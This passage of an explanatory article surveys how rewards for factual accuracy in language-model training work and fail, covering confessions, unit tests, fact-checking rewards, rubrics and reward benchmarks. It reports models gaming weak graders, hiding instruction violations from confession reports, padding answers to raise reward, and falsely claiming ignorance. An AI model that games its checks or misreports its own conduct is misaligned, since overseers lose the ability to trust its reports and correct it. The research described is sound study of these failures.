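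Their repair rewards abstention only when none of the sampled answers is correct. If any is correct, abstaining receives the same penalty as a wrong answer. Training also begins with a stage that uses a right-or-wrong reward on part of the data to build up accuracy. The model trained this way got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed reward. But the rule does not distinguish a single lucky guess from knowledge, so it can penalise an honest "I don't know" from a model that is usually wrong.

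Preference-style training can also reward candour if the preferred answers in the training pairs are candid. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to constructed pairs. For questions about invented researchers, the preferred answer admitted ignorance and the rejected one made up facts. For questions about real, well-known researchers, the preferred answer was informative and the rejected one falsely denied knowing them. The reward model computed its score from the internal activity of a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and this activity may partly reflect what that model knows.

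In the first attempts, the policy increasingly denied knowing real people as well. The training data had unequal numbers of the two kinds of question, and the policy could keep raising its score without limit. The problem was fixed by balancing the questions and aiming for the typical score of a preferred answer instead of the highest possible score. The demonstration used one small model and single questions.

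### Confessions

The rewards for abstaining still combine honesty and usefulness in one number, while OpenAI's confession method rewards honesty separately. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report listing the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. The main answer's reward does not depend on the report, so admitting to a violation does not lower that reward. OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained.

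OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it didn't confess is higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

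In another experiment, OpenAI deliberously used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, and it eventually confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful report backed by evidence is easier to produce than a consistent false one that fools the grader.

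Most failures to confess came from misunderstanding an instruction or not noticing a mistake. Of the four cases, a confession can expose a lie or a guess stated as knowledge, but not a sincere error. Confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that training confessions into the same network could make its main answers worse. It instead puts honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

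The grader of a confession still reads text, which limits what the method can teach. A commenter in the online discussion *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that a report of "this is fine" can be as hard to verify as the original answer. For example, a grader can catch a false report of a sentence's length by counting the words, but needs medical knowledge to check a model's report that its medical claim is well supported.

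## Rewards that check correctness

To catch a false medical claim, a grader needs something to check it against. A verifiable reward builds that check into training. Developers attach a unit test, a proof checker or a reference answer to each task, and a program turns the result into a number. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that this lets developers score large numbers of answers in mathematics and code without having a person read each one. Fact-checking systems, written rubrics and reward models that reason extend checking to answers that no simple program can grade.

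### Unit tests and proof checkers

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The reward is usually 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

A wrong program can pass if no test covers the inputs it fails on. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found such programs among the answers that public benchmarks mark as correct. One task asked for the average of the whole numbers from n to m, rounded to the nearest whole number. The program marked correct always rounded down, so it would fail whenever the average ended in a half. The program marked wrong handled these cases properly.

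How much this matters depends on how often the starting model writes correct programs. A correct program and a wrong one that passes earn the same reward, so the tilted policy keeps them in their original proportion and mostly removes the programs that fail. With k = 5 and a reward of 1 for passing, two invented problems turn out very differently:

| | Correct | Wrong but passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
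| Easy problem, before training | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Easy problem, after training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Hard problem, before training | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Hard problem, after training | 18% | 71% | 11% |

On the hard problem the pass rate rises from 5% to 89%, but four in five of the passing programs are wrong.

A proof checker is harder to exploit than a set of tests. It confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, and the reward is 1 if it accepts the proof. An accepted proof covers every case, so there are no untested inputs. The remaining risk is that someone has to translate the theorem into the checker's formal language and may do so incorrectly. If the translation adds an assumption, the policy can earn the reward by proving something much easier than the original theorem.

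### Reference answers

When a question has a short known answer, developers can use it as a reference to score the policy's answer. The strictest rule gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. A looser rule measures word overlap by the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the policy's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the policy's answer). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes both rules in models that learn to search for information. Search-R1 rewards only exact matches, while ReSearch rewards word overlap and gives a little credit for following the required format.

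Word overlap works for names and dates but can fail badly on sentences. Suppose the reference is "Antibiotics do not shorten a cold". The false answer "Antibiotics do shorten a cold" contains five of the six words and no others, so its F1 score is 0.91. The correct answer "No, they have no effect on viruses" shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

A language model can judge whether two differently worded answers agree. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and otherwise has a language model return 0 or 1. This gives credit for correct paraphrases but adds the judge's errors to the reward. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues had a second language model regrade answers to TruthfulQA, and up to a third of the grades changed.

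The reference answer can also be wrong. Land and Bikel quote a school mathematics question in which two neighbours each eat 4 apples a day for 30 days. The benchmark's answer is 150 apples, but the correct answer is 240. A policy trained on that reference would earn the reward only by answering 150. Even when the reference is correct, a lucky guess earns the reward, because the check doesn't cover the reasoning.

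### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer about antibiotics may contain twenty claims, and no single reference covers them all. To compute a fact-checking reward, a system splits the answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, and counts how many the evidence supports.

One such method, FactGRPO, computes its reward from the number of supported claims S and the total number of claims T:

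S / (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (a judge's rating of relevance)

In the configuration its developers released, λ is zero. The first term alone behaves as follows:

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | S / (1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics do not shorten a cold | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Antibiotics shorten a cold | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Antibiotics shorten a cold, plus nine true facts about the history of penicillin | 9 | 10 | 0.82 |

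The padded false answer scores higher than the short correct one unless the relevance rating has enough weight. In their October 2026 comparison, Amatya and colleagues found that the first term outweighed the relevance term. The average reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography.

About 36% of the biographies written after FactGRPO training contained irrelevant claims of this kind. Other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher rates, up to about 46%, so FactGRPO did not noticeably increase padding. But the researchers ran it for only a tenth of the published number of steps, and longer training could lead to more padding.

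A reward can also favour answers that are too short. FAITH, another of the five methods in the comparison, rewards short answers to factual questions. When the researchers asked the trained model for biographies, it wrote about one sentence each. Its precision, the share of claims that were supported, was the highest of all at 37%, but the average biography contained only 0.4 supported claims. The untrained model had a precision of 35% and averaged 12 supported claims per biography.

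None of the five methods substantially improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two tests with long answers and two with short ones. The researchers trained each method only once, often for less time than its developers had, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Larger models or longer training might give better results.

The fact-checker also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It treats a true claim as false if it finds no evidence for it. Switching its source from web search to the subject's Wikipedia article lowered measured precision by about 20 points, a larger change than any training method produced among the models that wrote long answers.

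### Rewards from word counts

Checking every sentence with a language model is slow, because training repeats the check across thousands of answers. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, replace it with a count. Their method, CorVer, extracts the subject and object of each sentence and counts how often their words occur near each other in Wikipedia:

| Number of co-occurrences | Reward for the sentence |
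|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

The reward also compares the final answer with a reference and checks its format. The researchers use the counts only during training, so the finished model answers without consulting Wikipedia.

To test whether the counts predict correctness, the researchers judged 700 sentences by hand. When the count was zero, 24% were correct, compared with 81% when it was 20 or more. The signal is useful on average but crude, because CorVer discards the relation between subject and object. "Antibiotics shorten colds" and "antibiotics do not shorten colds" could both produce the pair "antibiotics" and "colds" and earn the same reward, leaving only the reference answer to distinguish them.

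The method nevertheless improved accuracy in all 30 combinations of six models and five benchmarks. The average gain was 9.6 percentage points on TruthfulQA but only 2.3 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which all the models did poorly before training with the method. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 2.2% to 3.9% on SimpleQA. Fan and colleagues suggest that the rewards help a model select and connect facts it already knows, which would explain why the gains are small when it knows few of the answers.

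Tests on the same Llama model separate the effects of the two main signals. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 36.4% before training, 40.5% after training without the counts, and 46.8% with the full reward, so the counts accounted for more than half of the gain. They also shortened training, which on two Qwen models took less than a fifth of the time needed by the most accurate competing method.

Accuracy rose most on questions about the most popular subjects, by 12.3 points. It also rose by 7.0 points on questions about the least popular subjects, where the counts might be expected to penalize true statements.

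These accuracy figures do not distinguish refusals from wrong answers, and CorVer's reward penalises both equally, which encourages guessing. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, FactGRPO raised their Llama model's accuracy on SimpleQA from 3.4% to 5.2%, but the model also declined far fewer questions, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 15% to 53%. CorVer's small gains on SimpleQA could have come with a similar increase in errors.

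### Written rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain. A judge, usually a language model, marks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. For the antibiotics question, a doctor might write:

- States that antibiotics do not shorten a cold (3 points)
- Explains that viruses cause colds (1 point)
- Says when to see a doctor (1 point)

Answer C fails the most important criterion and can earn at most 2 points out of 5. The doctor has in effect supplied a reference answer, split into criteria. But an answer loses no points for a false claim that no criterion mentions, so it could earn all 5 points and also recommend a dangerous dose of another drug.

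Writing a rubric for every question is expensive, so some developers have a language model generate them. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that generated rubrics often make judges worse. They tested judges on RewardBench 2, where most tasks involve picking the one good answer out of four. A small Qwen judge chose correctly 57.0% of the time without rubrics and 50.6% with rubrics it had generated. With its own rubrics, a stronger DeepSeek judge got better at checking whether answers followed precise instructions (from 45.0% to 56.7%) but worse at judging factuality (from 69.1% to 65.0%).

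The researchers had a language model classify the small judge's failures. In 34% of them, the rubric lacked a criterion that mattered, and in 24% it was too rigid or did not fit the answers. The rubric generator had seen only the question, so it could hardly write a criterion to catch the particular false claim an answer would contain. Human-written rubrics in specialised tests do not necessarily have this weakness, and Yue and colleagues do not criticise them.

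A reusable guide for each subject, which told the judge how to compare answers and what to prioritise, gave better results. With one, the DeepSeek judge reached 84.4% on factuality. However, a language model wrote the guide after seeing 100 examples from that part of the benchmark with their correct labels, so some of the gain may come from learning how the benchmark's builders choose labels.

### Reward models that reason before judging

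An ordinary reward model scores an answer in one step, while a reasoning reward model first writes out an analysis of the answer and then gives a verdict or rating, which becomes the reward. Because it can redo a calculation or trace a program line by line, it may catch errors that an ordinary reward model would miss.

Reasoning helps less when the judge lacks the relevant fact. In tests by Yue and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning reward model called RRM chose the right answer on 76.7% of mathematics items but only 55.4% of factuality items. A 7-billion-parameter model from another family, RM-R1, scored 61.4% and 36.4%. A small Qwen judge without this special training did about as well as RM-R1 on mathematics (59.0%) but much better on factuality (52.2%). The models differ in other ways, but the pattern makes sense because a judge can work out a sum from the question but has to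 already know a fact such as someone's birthday.

The judge and the policy may also have learned the same misconceptions from similar training text. Fan and colleagues suggest that using one model's uncertain knowledge to check another's can become circular. If both have learned the false claim that antibiotics shorten colds, a longer analysis may only produce better arguments for answer C. The reward model in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) saves computation by reasoning only when it is uncertain, but a judge that is confident in a misconception would skip the analysis.

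### Testing reward models for factuality

Researchers testing whether reward models favour true answers need sets of answers that they already know to be true or false. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built 475 such sets for *RewardBench 2* from questions that people had asked chatbots. They collected ordinary answers and also told language models to write answers with subtle factual errors. Two other language models then judged each answer, and the researchers kept it only if both agreed on whether it was accurate. Each set has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so a reward model that scores at random is right 25% of the time.

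The agreement rule removes many careless labels. It also excludes answers the two judges disagree on, which probably include some of the hardest to check, and it misses errors that both judges make.

| Reward model or judge | Factuality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | 87.2% | 72.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 74.9% |
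| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with subject guides | 84.4% | 84.7% |

The first four rows come from Malik and colleagues and the last two from the 2026 tests by Yue and colleagues, who left out the examples used to write the guides. Even the judge with the best factuality score in the table preferred a false answer in about one item in eight. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page lists the benchmark as not yet saturated, meaning it can still separate strong models from weaker ones.

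Some of the apparent errors are faults in the benchmark. Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels by comparing the choices of 114 models. Stronger models should choose the correct answer more often than weaker ones, so if they choose the answer marked correct less often, the label may be wrong. Land and Bikel reviewed by hand the 20 factuality items in RewardBench 2 that showed this pattern most clearly, and judged about half to be mislabeled. One prompt asked for a description of a "frozen Venusian planet". The answer marked correct replied that Venus is hot, while a rejected answer acknowledged this and then described the imaginary frozen world.

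The audit checked the 20 most suspicious of 380 items, not a random sample, so it does not imply that half of all the labels are wrong. Ten wrong labels would be less than 3% of the 380. The real number could be higher, because the method misses wrong labels that strong models agree with. But unless it is much higher, wrong labels explain only a small part of the gap between the top score and 100%.

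The audit also casts doubt on the benchmark scores of a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. On items with suspect labels across several preference benchmarks, it agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. The model may have seen the benchmark items in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public tests. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public. When the model appeared in 2025, it led on every benchmark its developers tried, and the blogger zhilin123 asked in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* whether reward modelling was essentially solved. The audit suggests that exposure to the test items or excessive tuning explains at least part of that lead.

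A model can also get worse in one area as it improves in others. *VERA* (2026) adapted an 8-billion-parameter judge and raised its scores on five parts of RewardBench 2, including factuality, but lowered its accuracy on safety from 81% to 50%. A developer who wants a reward model to favour true answers therefore has to check the factuality score separately from the average.

### Helping raters to see errors

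Developers can keep using preferences but help raters notice false claims. Yang and colleagues point out that evaluators may need this help when a task approaches or exceeds expert difficulty. In the earlier formula, help raises d, the share of raters who spot the error, which in turn raises the true answer's share of the votes.

A critique is a written list of possible errors in an answer, usually produced by another language model. Checking a specific objection is easier for the rater than searching the whole answer for mistakes. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and each tries to expose the other's errors. Someone who knows no medicine might still follow an argument over whether a quoted trial supports one of the answers. Debate favours the truth only if false claims are harder to defend than true ones, which may not hold when a model is persuasive. Raters can also use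 search tools to find evidence, but they must then work out for themselves which answer it supports.

The 2025 results described earlier are mixed. Jain and colleagues found that quotations from search results helped less experienced raters, but adding the AI system's reasoning and verdict, which resembles a critique, gave no significant gain. The AI judges tested by Findeis and colleagues improved much more once they could run the code.

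Evidence does not settle every claim, even for careful readers. In 2026, two of the researchers working with Amatya labelled their 300 claims and agreed on 78% of them. Both judged that 24 of the items were not claims. Better tools would probably not remove all of this disagreement, since some of it is about what a sentence asserts and how much support is enough.

### Do these rewards close the gap?

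There is a strong case for rewarding correctness when claims can be checked reliably. A false answer loses the reward even if nine in ten raters would have missed the error, and it gains nothing from sounding confident or agreeing with the user. The control experiment by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, supports this. The benefit can also extend beyond the training questions. Fan and colleagues trained on questions from two datasets, and accuracy also rose on four benchmarks built from other questions.

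Faults in a check are often easier to repair than faults in raters' judgement. A developer who discovers that a program fails when an average ends in a half can add a test for that case, and every later program has to pass it. But if most raters believe a medical myth, collecting more of their votes only strengthens the reward model's preference for answers that repeat it.

The objection to these rewards is that a check is still a proxy for correctness. It replaces errors that look right to raters with errors that pass the test, and optimisation amplifies both. On the hard programming problem above, most of the programs that passed the tests were wrong, so those tests were no better than a reward model misled by most of its raters. Scoring by word overlap can reward an answer that contradicts the reference, and a fact-checker can reward irrelevant facts. Only a formal proof comes close to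 guaranteeing correctness, and few questions from ordinary users have one.

People still have to make some judgements that checks cannot. Amatya and colleagues tried to fix their measure by using a language model to remove irrelevant claims. For the methods that gave long answers, this lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions. But human readers agreed with only 55% of the removals, so relevance was harder to check than truth. Tone is also a matter of preference, and no check can settle disputes about values, such as how a health service should weigh one patient's wish for antibiotics against the spread of drug resistance.

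The two positions are compatible when applied to particular claims instead of whole answers. Checks can close most of the gap when correct answers are much more common than wrong answers that pass. Otherwise, they may only move the errors to places that the check doesn't cover and the rater doesn't examine.

### Combining checks and preferences

Developers therefore use both kinds of reward. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, for example, describes signals for correctness and for users' approval. Malik and colleagues note that developers build some preference pairs from known correct answers, so correctness checks can also influence the policy through a reward model.

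Research systems combine correctness checks with preference scores more explicitly. *RLAR* (2026) uses a language model to write checking programs, such as tests for numerical accuracy and consistent units, and combines them with existing preference-trained reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2. The programs can check the parts of an answer that have definite rules, and the reward models can score the rest by preference.

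The result also depends on how the developer combines the signals. If the developer adds them in a weighted sum, as in the earlier GPT-4o example, raters who share the user's belief can raise answer C's total score above A's even with the correctness check.

The developer could instead give every answer that fails the check the same low reward and use the preference score to rank only those that pass. C then loses however much raters like it, and their slight preference for B over A decides between the two correct answers. *Internalizing the Future* uses a related rule in mathematics. It adds a tool-use bonus only under certain conditions, to stop the policy from collecting the bonus without solving the problem.

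How well a gate works depends heavily on how accurate its check is. If the check rejects correct paraphrases, the policy learns to copy the wording of the reference answers. If it accepts C by mistake, the preference score determines the reward, and the same raters' preferences push the policy towards the false answer.
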